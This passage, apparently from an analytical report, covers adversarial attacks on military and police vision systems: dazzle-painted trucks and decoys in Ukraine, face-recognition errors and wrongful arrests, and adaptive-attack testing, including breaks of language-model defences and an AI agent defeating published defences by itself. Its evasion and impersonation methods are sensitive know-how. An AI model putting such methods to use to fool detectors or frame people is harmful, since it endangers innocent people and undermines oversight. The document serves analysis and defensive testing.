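RAND's doubts about patches depend partly on distance. Zhang and colleagues considered surveillance from up to 250 kilometres away, and thought a patch might have to be the size of a football field. But a small attack drone flies into its target, so any pattern on a truck it attacks will eventually appear large in its camera's view.

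The number of pixels that an object covers is roughly

pixels = *f* × size ÷ distance

where *f* is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. For a camera with an *f* of 1,500, an eight-metre truck with stripes 30 centimetres wide gives these figures:

| Distance | Pixels along the truck | Pixels across one stripe |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 400 | 15 |
| 100 m | 120 | 4.5 |
| 300 m | 40 | 1.5 |
| 1,500 m | 8 | 0.3 |

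When a stripe covers less than a pixel, black and white merge into grey. A zoom lens raises the focal length *f* and moves all these distances outwards, so the effect depends on how many pixels the truck covers, however far away it is. RAND's most useful result was that, at some sizes in the image, the detectors could still locate the Jeep although the camera could no longer record the patch clearly. This result therefore applies to close drones too. A drone may spot a truck at that stage and keep following it as it approaches. Broad stripes stay visible from farther away than a finely detailed patch, which gives crude paint one advantage over an optimised pattern.

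Zhang and colleagues also calculated that a patch that worked in 99% of frames would still let software identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, but a truck with the same paint on every side is likely to fool software for many frames in a row.

An attacker who can alter video after it leaves the camera can use the same pattern against vehicles at different distances. In 2024 van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, attacked a detector they had trained on footage of military and civilian vehicles 1 to 4.5 kilometres away. They computed one faint pattern and laid it over every frame, changing no pixel by more than 8 levels out of 255. A pattern prepared with vehicles at 1,500 metres cut detection scores at the other distances by a median of more than 95%. One prepared with only two of the vehicles did the same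 to the other seven.

This white-box attack requires access to the model and to either the camera or its video stream. Van Lier and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely against a well-protected military system, but very damaging if it happened. Together with the Jeep test, their result suggests that detectors are vulnerable at long range too, but that an attacker on the ground has great difficulty getting a fine pattern through the air and the lens intact.

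### Tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks

During the war in Ukraine, satellite pictures from about August 2023 showed that Russian forces had laid old tyres across the wings and fuselages of their bombers. This baffled many observers. One theory was that the tyres would confuse Ukrainian missiles and drones that identify a target by matching it against a stored image, because they break up the long straight edges and smooth surfaces of an aircraft viewed from above.

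Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, supported the theory in September 2024. She called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) treats her remarks as confirmation of what the tyres were for. They confirm that the method can work in principle, but she was talking about AI models in general and gave no figures for any Ukrainian weapon or for how many aircraft the tyres had saved.

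In late May 2026, pictures of striped Russian army trucks began to circulate on social media. Newdick identified Ural and KAMAZ models in two designs, one with zebra stripes and the other with a swirling, leaf-like pattern. The paint covered most of each vehicle, including the wheels. People quickly compared it to the "dazzle" camouflage of First World War ships, which made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course and speed.

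The purpose of the stripes is a reasonable inference. The stripes appeared while Ukraine was attacking supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with an American drone called the Hornet. According to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, an operator reportedly picks a target, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then dives at it without further guidance. This could let one person supervise several drones.

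Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that such software learns from cues like forest-green paint, so patterns missing from its database would "certainly" affect it. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, agreed. Neither had tested the drones' software.

Ukrainian analysts cited in UNIAN's Russian-language report *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны* were more sceptical. They pointed out that dazzle paint was designed to defeat optical rangefinders on distant ships, and that machine vision works on quite different principles. This is a good objection to the historical comparison, but it doesn't answer Humphreys, because the stripes don't need to mislead anyone about a truck's speed if they make it look unlike the trucks a model was trained on.

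Defence Express, quoted in *Тактика от 100 години* on the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, objected that the paint would hardly fool a human operator, who might not even notice it through a thermal camera. The point about thermal cameras is strong, because they record heat rather than colour. The point about operators depends on how they work. Someone watching a single drone's video will see a striped truck sooner than a green one, but an operator supervising several drones and waiting for the software to flag targets may never look at a truck it has missed.

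Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that develops military technology, says that a human always authorises a strike. This protects better against decoys than against concealment, because a reviewer can reject a false alarm but cannot approve a strike on a target that never appears on the screen.

Nobody has published a measurement of whether the stripes work. Vesti.bg reports that Tochnyi, an open-source monitoring group, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, but a count of hits doesn't include the striped trucks that drones flew past. Even a fair comparison would need a lot of trucks. If drones hit 10% of the plain trucks on a road and one of 20 striped ones, the paint would seem to halve the risk. But even if the paint did nothing, there would be a 39% chance that drones would hit at most one of those 20. Commanders might also paint the trucks that use the most dangerous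 roads, which would make effective paint look useless.

Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish translation of an article in *The Economist*, reports that some Russian drones now have dazzle patterns, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptors. A Baltic Fleet warship at Kronstadt has windows painted on its hull to make it look like waterfront buildings, according to Geekweek's *Domy malowane na okrętach. Tak Rosja chce zmylić ukraińskie drony*. The ship's position is known, so the paint is probably meant to fool low-flying drones. Geekweek notes that there is no evidence that the paint deceives modern recognition systems.

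### What happens once the software has seen the stripes

Suppose a simple detector gives a vehicle 2 points for dark green paint, 2 for a truck's outline and 1 for wheels, and reports anything that scores at least 3.5. A plain truck scores 5. Stripes remove the green and obscure half the outline, so a striped truck scores 2 and the detector misses it.

The model's developers now add pictures of striped trucks, labelled as trucks, and retrain it. If it learns to give 2.5 points for stripes, the striped truck scores 4.5, so the stripes now help the model recognise the truck. Newdick makes the same point about the real trucks, since a drone trained to detect stripes would find few other striped objects on the battlefield. But a truck painted with swirls still scores 2, so the developers have to add pictures of swirled trucks and retrain the model again.

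The disguise therefore works best while it is rare. Each new striped truck is likely to be photographed, and pictures like those that Russian and Ukrainian channels posted in May could be used to train recognition systems. A fleet painted in many different patterns would be harder for these systems to learn than a fleet painted in one, as long as new patterns kept appearing.

Humphreys told RFE/RL that retraining would take thousands of pictures of dazzle-painted vehicles, and that the Russians could then change the paint. Developers can generate many of those pictures by putting random patterns on computer models of trucks. Training on these pictures makes a detector rely on shape rather than paint. Retraining worked very well in RAND's radar simulation, but that was an easy case because every vehicle had identical reflectors in the same place.

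Software that ignores paint can confuse civilian vehicles with military ones on roads they share, because green paint may be part of what distinguishes an army truck from a commercial one. De Cubber warns that developers who train software to recognise military buses would not want it to classify school buses as military.

According to Infobae, Brave1 acknowledged that Russia was adapting but claimed that Ukraine was adapting faster. Brave1's spokesman declined to give RFE/RL specifics. Ukraine has reason to conceal which disguises its software can defeat, and to tell Russia that the paint is useless whether or not it is. The statement is therefore weak evidence that Ukraine has retrained the drones, and even weaker evidence that the retraining worked.

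### Wooden radars and mannequins

Decoys have been used for longer in the war in Ukraine, mostly to fool human observers. Two US air defence officers, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describe how Ukrainian units protect their few Patriot air defence systems with imitations made of painted wood, metal and broken parts. A team stays nearby to move the pieces, as a real crew would. After a strike, people may even come to tow away the "destroyed" radar.

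Russian officials claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using them. The officers take this as evidence that the decoys work. They are probably partly right, but officials at war also exaggerate, and a crew that destroys one launcher may report a whole system.

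The dummies don't need to be very good, because both armies use cheap drones that take poor pictures, and jamming makes the pictures worse. If an enemy can't tell 14 dummies from 7 real batteries, only one strike in three will hit a real battery. Even if analysts recognise a dummy the next day, the real battery has had time to move.

Using a second sensor to check for radar signals should help identify decoys, since a wooden radar transmits nothing. But Ukrainian crews keep their real radars silent much of the time, so a silent radar isn't necessarily fake.

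The Patriot evidence concerns human analysts, so it doesn't show how often a dummy would fool software. A newer Russian decoy seems to be aimed at software. In November 2026, The Moscow Times' *Россия стала использовать фальшивые позиции с манекенами солдат* (2026) reported on roadside pickup trucks in occupied Ukraine with dummy machine guns and mannequins in helmets and camouflage, which imitate the mobile teams that shoot down drones. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) adds that a Ukrainian monitoring channel has also seen mannequins in roadside dugouts.

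According to UNN, the mannequins are probably meant to deceive the newer Hornet-2 drones, which Russian bloggers say can identify targets by themselves. A Russian pro-war channel quoted in The Moscow Times said it was hard to tell how effective the mannequins were. RFE/RL puts the price of a Hornet at about $6,000, and a pickup truck used as a decoy could cost as much unless it is already a wreck. The gain would come from diverting the drone from a real gun crew or fuel tanker.

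The side operating the drones can learn more from decoys than from concealment. A strike on a dummy usually leaves video that an analyst can study afterwards, while a truck that drives past undetected leaves nothing to learn from. Zhang and colleagues note that false alarms such as these strikes immediately give the defender, here the drone operator, training examples.

### Face recognition in Ukraine and Gaza

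Reuters reported in March 2022 that Ukraine's defence ministry had begun using Clearview AI, an American search engine for faces. Hoan Ton-That, its chief executive, said Clearview held more than 10 billion pictures from the web, including over 2 billion from the Russian social network VKontakte. Suggested uses included screening people at checkpoints, identifying the dead and reuniting refugees with their families.

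*The Washington Post* reported that by April, Ukrainian officials had run more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russian soldiers. Volunteers said they had used the results to tell the families of 582 dead Russians, sometimes sending photographs of the bodies. In November 2023, *Time* reported that more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using Clearview and that it had helped them identify over 230,000 Russians who had taken part in the invasion. Ukrainian officials also used it to look for collaborators.

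These figures count how often the software was used and are little evidence of its accuracy. Injuries and decay make a dead face harder to match, and a relative who receives a photograph of the wrong body has no easy way to correct the mistake. A critic quoted by Reuters warned that a false match at a checkpoint could get a civilian killed. Ton-That said that police and soldiers should never rely on the software alone. With a database that large, even one false match per million comparisons would produce about 10,000 wrong pictures per search, so the risk of a wrong identification depends heavily on how strictly the system ranks the results and who checks them.

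Sheera Frenkel reported in *The New York Times* in March 2024 that Israel began using face recognition in Gaza to search for the hostages Hamas had taken in October 2023. The military then extended it to finding people with ties to Hamas and other armed groups, and set up cameras at checkpoints on the roads that Palestinians used to flee south. It used software from an Israeli company, Corsight, which worked poorly on grainy footage and partly hidden faces, so intelligence officers supplemented it with Google Photos. One officer told Frenkel that the technology had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants.

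Soldiers detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha at one of these checkpoints in November 2023. Israeli intelligence officials told Frenkel that cameras had scanned his face and software had found him on a list of wanted people. Abu Toha, who denied any link to Hamas, said soldiers beat and interrogated him before releasing him two days later. By these accounts, the software identified him correctly but the list was wrong, so more accurate face recognition would not have helped him.

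These four news reports describe accidental errors and mention no attempts to fool the software. That is weak evidence that nobody tried, because the software was used on dead people, who can't disguise themselves, on prisoners, who have little chance to, and at checkpoints, where soldiers can order people to uncover their faces. Anyone who did get past a camera in disguise would also have good reason not to tell a journalist.

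People who expect a search can prepare for it in other ways. A soldier can delete old pictures from VKontakte before being sent to the front, although copies may already be in the database. Clearview takes names from the web pages where it finds faces, so an intelligence service could post an officer's real photograph under a false name. A correct match would then identify the officer as someone else.

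## What deception does to the value of a police match

When a live camera sends an alert, officers have to judge how likely the person in front of them is to be the one on the watchlist. The likelihood depends on how many wanted people the system detects and how many bystanders it flags by mistake. If wanted people evade the camera, the remaining alerts are less likely to be correct.

### How evasion weakens the remaining alerts

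In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90% of those 20 and raises a false alert for one in 10,000 of the others. It produces 18 correct alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 64% of its alerts are correct.

If the wanted people disguise themselves and the system detects only 20% of them, it produces 4 correct alerts and still about 10 false ones, because the bystanders have not changed. Only 4 of about 14 alerts (29%) are then correct, although the software and its threshold are the same.

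If *W* wanted people and *N* others pass the camera, the detection rate is *d* and the false alert rate is *f*, then

share of correct alerts = *W* × *d* ÷ (*W* × *d* + *N* × *f*)

Evasion lowers *d* but does not change *f*. Officers would notice that a larger share of their stops were mistakes, but they could not tell why. The police would also have received about 4 correct alerts and 10 false ones if only four or five wanted people had walked past, all undisguised.

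Police who suspect evasion may lower the threshold. Suppose this raises detection of the disguised people from 20% to 50% but increases the false alert rate tenfold. The table compares the results of lowering the threshold, leaving it unchanged and raising it.

| | Wanted people detected, out of 20 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disguises | 18 | 10 | 64% |
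| Disguises, same threshold | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Disguises, lower threshold | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Disguises, higher threshold | 2 | 1 | 67% |

Lowering the threshold finds six more wanted people but also produces 90 more false alerts. That might be acceptable if the six are dangerous and a mistaken stop means a short conversation, but less so if officers handcuff people first. Officers may also stop taking alerts seriously when ten out of eleven are wrong.

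Raising the threshold gives the highest share of correct alerts in the table, even though the system then misses 18 of the 20 wanted people. A police force that judged its cameras only by that share could therefore think it had solved the problem after making it worse.

### What British police have recorded

London has the largest published record in Britain. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from live deployments between September 2024 and September 2025. Police scanned more than three million faces and put the false alert rate at 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. There were 10 false alerts. The force had not published a 2026 edition when Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* appeared, so these are still the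 latest annual figures.

If each arrest followed a correct alert, at least 962 of 972 alerts (99%) were correct. The true share is probably a little higher, since some correct alerts do not end in an arrest. The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes a deployment where officers briefly questioned a man and let him go after an alert about restrictions a court had placed on him.

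London's rate of about one false alert per 300,000 faces is a thirtieth of the rate in the invented example, so evasion would reduce the reliability of London's alerts much less. With 20 wanted people among 100,000 passers-by, a fall in detection from 90% to 20% would reduce the share of correct alerts only from 98% to 92%. The police would lose most of their arrests but could trust an alert almost as much as before. For the share of correct alerts to fall as steeply as in the example, there would have to be a looser threshold, poorer pictures or fewer wanted people in the crowd.

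More recent trials have had equally few false alerts but very different numbers of arrests. The Croydon figures come from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* and LBC's *Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*. The railway station figures come from Liang (2026), *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

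| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Arrests per 100,000 faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | More than 3 million | 10 | 962 | About 32 |
| Fixed cameras in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 | 37 |
| British Transport Police trial at London stations | More than 500,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sussex Police reported 61 alerts, all correct, from 180,000 faces, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*.

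The London arrests are good evidence against the claim that wanted people generally evade these cameras. In Victoria, where signs and a police van announced the cameras, officers handcuffed a man in a hoodie and baseball cap after an alert. The force made about 2,500 of these arrests between the start of 2024 and May 2026, and UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London* puts the total above 3,000 six months later. But the force was also using the cameras more often, so the growing total doesn't show whether wanted people are becoming harder to catch.

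These records also can't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. The number of arrests depends on how many wanted people walked past and what share of them the system detected, and police know neither figure. The 962 arrests could mean that about 1,070 wanted people passed and the system detected 90% of them, or that about 4,800 passed and it detected 20%. Both are possible because the Metropolitan Police watchlist held about 17,000 people in May 2026.

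Many misses have nothing to do with disguise. Forces usually compile their own watchlists, so a man wanted in Manchester may set off no alert outside a football match in London, as the national police lead for face recognition, Ben Russell, told LBC. The railway trial had produced no correct alerts after scanning 330,000 faces, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). At the Metropolitan Police's arrest rate, scanning that many faces would have led to about 160 arrests. A short watchlist or a strict threshold seems a more likely explanation than disguises, because much the same people use London's streets and its stations.

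The extra false alerts from a lower threshold might not affect all ethnic groups equally. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's 10 false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten alerts are too few to show a pattern, but if a lower threshold produced hundreds with the same imbalance, it would be hard to attribute to chance.

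### Making someone else a suspect

Impersonation can give police a convincing match to a person who was never there. Someone who commits a crime in a realistic mask of another person, or who alters the video after it leaves the camera, can produce footage that shows an innocent person's face at the scene. The software compares the pictures correctly, so a more accurate recogniser is more likely to name the innocent person.

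Suppose a police force searches 10,000 images a year and one in 1,000 shows an attacker using another person's face. Ten innocent people could become suspects each year, even if the software never mistook one person for another by chance resemblance.

This is less dangerous with a live camera, because officers can reach the attacker within minutes and see the mask, whereas a detective who searches recorded footage a week later has only the picture. Evaders can also cast suspicion on others without meaning to. In Petrelli and colleagues' trial, software repeatedly mistook disguised volunteers for the same bearded man.

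The experiments with masks, printed T-shirts and injected face swaps described above demonstrated the technical steps separately. None tested whether police would pursue the person whose face the attacker had used.

None of the known wrongful arrests has been proven to be a deliberate framing. This is only limited reassurance, because a successful frame would look like an ordinary false match or a guilty suspect with a poor alibi. But most criminals gain more from going unrecognised than from having someone else recognised, and a scarf is cheaper than a mask of a particular person. A person with a grudge, or a government trying to discredit a dissident, has a stronger motive to frame someone.

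### Wrongful arrests in the United States

US police have wrongfully arrested someone because of a face recognition match in at least 16 known cases, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, cited in September 2026 in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, written by Yu and Wessler for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), names 14 people who were wrongfully arrested. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine documented cases as of March 2026.

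The true number is probably higher, because a defendant may never learn that police used the software. Wessler says officers sometimes deliberately avoid recording its use. The ACLU's list includes a man arrested in New York, but a spokesman for the city's police disputed that the force had made false arrests based on matches, according to Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics*. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the 16 arrests without knowing how many searches police run.

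As far as anyone knows, these were mistakes by software and investigators, and nobody had spoofed the recogniser. The closest case to induced suspicion is that of Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee.

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to commit a series of bank thefts in Fargo and neighbouring West Fargo, North Dakota. West Fargo police, who had a licence for the face search engine Clearview AI, used it to search for the photograph on one of the fake cards. It returned a picture of Lipps from social media. The police considered the match too weak to seek charges but forwarded it to detectives in Fargo, according to Biometric Update's *Fargo facial recognition saga sees police admit errors*.

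The Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that their colleagues had run the search on pictures from surveillance cameras, their chief later said in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026). A match to one of those pictures would have suggested that Lipps was at the bank, whereas the match to the fake card showed at most that her face was on it. The chief also pointed out that a person whose photograph appears on a fake card has not necessarily used it, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026), a Hungarian report based on ABC News.

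US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, where she faced eight felony charges. Her bank records showed she was in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away, during the thefts. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. By then she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

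Lipps sued the city and Detective Lucas Heck in September 2026. Her complaint says that she did not look like the woman in the surveillance video and that no bank witness identified her (Biometric Update, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). The city and Heck deny that investigators relied on face recognition alone, but they admit that the force had no written policy or in-house training on it (Biometric Update, *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*). One of her lawyers said that the authorities had still not said that she was uninvolved (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

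It is unclear whether the card showed Lipps herself or a woman who resembled her. If it showed someone else, the software made an ordinary false match. If the thief had copied Lipps's photograph, the software matched the face correctly, but the police misjudged what the match proved. Even then, the thief probably wanted to get past a bank clerk, and there is no evidence that she meant to frame anyone.

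### What a human reviewer can correct

Officers can correct a false alert but not a miss. When they stop someone, they can compare the face with the stored photograph, ask for a name and check documents. Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's lead for live face recognition, said officers had identified all 10 false alerts as wrong and that no false alert had ever led to an arrest.

People wrongly stopped can still object to how officers treated them. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* describes the legal challenge that the anti-knife campaigner Shaun Thompson helped bring after London's live cameras misidentified him. The challenge failed in April 2026. Big Brother Watch, a privacy group that joined the challenge, says face recognition has caused false arrests elsewhere in London, but does not say whether these followed live alerts or searches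 of recorded images. If they followed searches, Chiswick's statement could also be true.

A detective comparing two photographs is in a weaker position than an officer on the street. The software has already picked the most similar face from a large database, so even a wrong candidate will often resemble the suspect. A detective who agrees that the faces look alike is partly repeating the software's comparison and adds little independent evidence.

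Witnesses can make the same mistake. If police put the software's candidate in a line-up with people who look less like the suspect, a witness has an obvious person to choose. Yu and Wessler say that such line-ups contributed to at least seven of the wrongful arrests. In Orlando, a hotel employee picked Beau Burgess out of a photo line-up that included a decades-old mugshot, according to Right on Crime, a conservative criminal justice campaign.

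Experiments confirm that a suggested answer can sway people who compare faces. In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or different people. Most labels were right, but accuracy fell when a label was wrong. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) found that such labels didn't affect how well volunteers could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, but did change how much similarity they required before calling two faces a match. The change was about the same whether volunteers believed the label came from a computer or a person.

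These volunteers had no suspect to question and faced no consequences for a wrong answer, so the size of the effect may differ in police work. But doing the job every day does not reliably prevent mistakes. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked people to find a target in lists of candidates that software had chosen from passport photographs. Students made mistakes on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system at work did no better. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate, so selection and thorough training seem to help.

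Evasion makes the reviewer's work harder. A force that lowers its threshold to catch disguised people gives reviewers more false alerts, and the correct alerts now show partly covered or altered faces. In the invented example above, a reviewer who rejected 90 of the 100 false alerts would leave 10 bystanders for officers to stop, while one who deferred to the software and rejected only 60 would leave 40.

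A reviewer also needs to know which picture the software searched for and who ran the search. Fargo's detectives were wrong about the picture. Maryland police accused Kimberlee Williams of bank fraud after an unknown member of an email list for investigators ran the search. The police compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked similar. Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) describes how Reno police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face.

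A reviewer sometimes confirms a false match even when the picture is clear. In August 2024, a man tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, and a security camera recorded his uncovered face. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a search on an image from the video and identified the man as Alain Vizcay Osorio. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, the images in the court file show two Black men with facial hair but different head shapes, haircuts and features. Kilmer still stated that they matched, and wrote only that he had found Osorio's photograph using "investigative tools". Osorio spent about two weeks in custody before prosecutors learned that he had been at work in Nebraska.

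In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit and ruled that the US Constitution forbids arresting someone on an AI match alone, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge has not yet decided whether Kilmer is liable.

Evidence that does not depend on the face is the best check on false matches, whether accidental or caused by deception. Bank records cleared Lipps, and work records cleared Osorio. Such records would also help someone whose face an attacker had copied with a mask, because the victim's phone and bank card would not have been at the scene. But Lipps, Osorio and Williams all lived hundreds of miles from the crimes. Someone who lives two streets away and spent the evening alone would find it much harder to disprove a false match, so such people are probably underrepresented among the known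 wrongful arrests.

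## Testing, safeguards and the decision to deploy

Lipps and Osorio were jailed before records cleared them. An agency can find some of a system's weaknesses by testing it before relying on it, but the testers have to try to deceive the system and change their methods when an attempt fails.

### Why a fixed test set cannot establish security

A laboratory can test every new product on the same pictures of masks, printed faces and patterned clothing, but this is a poor measure of security because developers learn to stop those attacks and attackers can use others. For example, a detector could stop all 500 attacks in a test set, yet an attacker who spends a week with the product might find a mask that gets past it nine times in ten.

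*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that researchers had tested almost no new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked 13 defences from leading conferences and got round all of them, although almost all the inventors had run adaptive tests.

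The inventors of the defences had often tested them with an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The k-Winners-Take-All defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to an image then made the output jump, so an attacker could no longer use the gradient to find which changes would help. But Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks using only a model's scores sometimes worked where gradient-based attacks failed. All their attacks used well-known tools, so the inventors could have found the weaknesses themselves.

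This history also suggests that, although an adaptive test can show that a defence is weak, a defence may pass only because the testers missed an attack that works.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared defences against printed patches that hide people from person detectors, using 94 kinds of patch and 11 detectors. The table shows how well the detectors found people with some of the defences switched on. The score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses people or raises false alarms.

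| Defence | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 77 | 56 |
| PAD (a patch remover, not presentation attack detection) | 76 | 41 |
| NAPGuard | 76 | 47 |
| LGS | 72 | 30 |
| Zmask | 57 | 6 |

Without any defence, the average was 31. The top three defences look equally good on average, but an attacker would choose the patch that gives the worst score. The patch remover PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for live video. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet did more to restore detection of the people wearing them, so a buyer should not judge a defence by how many attacks it detects.

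The researchers had designed these patches to defeat only the detectors. When they also took the defences into account, their attacks substantially bypassed the defences, though those with complex or randomised models held up relatively well. Defences for language models have failed in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 of them, most more than 90% of the time, although most of the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero.

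Adaptive attacks have so far needed experts, but that is becoming less true. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate them, but in *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent broke 13% of real published defences by itself, and a stronger model broke 21%. Models have improved a good deal since then, so an operator should not count on attackers lacking the skill to adapt.

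### What a useful test reports

Howard and colleagues distinguish three kinds of test. A technology test runs software on a fixed collection of images, a scenario test has volunteers act out the intended use, and an operational test takes place where the system is actually used. Technology tests are cheap and repeatable, but developers can inflate their results by training products on public collections. An agency can narrow down the products with a collection hidden from developers, then pay people to attack the best ones.

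The two reports below, both invented, could describe the same product.

| | Uninformative report | Useful report |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Not stated | Testers had the product and its manual, but not its internals |
| Budget | Not stated | Four people, three weeks, £2,000 for materials |
| Tries | One per attack | Up to 20 per tester, with changes after each failure |
| Successful attacks | 2% on average | Photographs 0%, videos 1%, masks 14% |
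| Honest people rejected | 1% | 1% in office light, 6% in dim light |

The buyer should measure the figure in the last row instead of taking it from the vendor. One system in Howard and colleagues' test had a target of 1% but rejected 25% to 44% of genuine users in good office light, depending on the phone.

Averages can hide a weakness even within one type of attack. Suppose pattern A fools a recogniser on photographs 1 to 5 out of ten, and pattern B on photographs 4 to 8. Each pattern succeeds half the time, but an attacker who uses the better one for each photograph succeeds on eight out of ten. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore suggests scoring each image by the best attack against it:

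accuracy under attack = average over all images of (lowest accuracy under any attack)

This is a worst case, since a real attacker may not know in advance which pattern will work.

### How repeated tries add up

The calculation for false matches in a large database also applies to an attacker who keeps trying. If each try has a 2% chance of success, the chance of failing 20 independent tries in a row is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance of succeeding at least once is about 33%.

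| Chance per try | 3 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6% | 33% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the chance that at least one of 20 attacks succeeds to no more than 2%, an operator needs a system that stops 99.9% of individual attacks. Otherwise, the operator needs to limit the number of tries.

Real attempts, like video frames, are often not independent. If 2% of masks always work and the rest never do, someone who wears one mask 20 times has a 2% chance of fooling the system at least once, while someone who wears 20 different masks has a 33% chance. Testers should therefore record how many different attacks succeeded as well as how many attempts did.

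A limit of three tries would reduce the 33% to 6%, but a fraudster with ten stolen identities can still make 30 tries. The limit also locks out honest people. The system that rejected 66% of iPhone users in dim light would reject 29% of them three times in a row if the errors were independent, and more if the same people kept failing.

### DARPA's SABER programme

The US military has the same problem with battlefield AI. DARPA set up SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) in 2025 to build a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would. According to DARPA's programme summary, *SABER*, the attacks known from research "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings".

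DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), concludes that laboratory results give an upper limit on what attacks on AI systems can do, and that nobody knows how close they would come to it in practice. Experimenters usually have the model's weights and complete control over its input, but an enemy first has to get access. An adversarial patch lying in a field also has to work despite glare, weather, movement and changing angles.

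That is plausible for a single printed patch, as RAND's Jeep test suggested, but an enemy may combine methods, for example by stealing a model over a network and using it to design a patch. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) says that nobody had combined physical, cyber and electronic attacks like this. It is a briefing for prospective contractors by the army officer who runs the programme. Laboratory tests of single attacks could therefore understate the danger as well as overstate it.

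SABER has two test systems. One is a self-driving ground vehicle that crosses rough terrain, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The other is a helicopter-style drone that flies reconnaissance or strike missions, and the red team tries to make those missions fail. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments. The red team starts without passwords or model weights, although DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the exercises will compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. The red team must also deal with several sensors at once and a human supervisor.

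DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness as

*R* = 1 ÷ (θ₁*P* + θ₂*T* + θ₃*C*)

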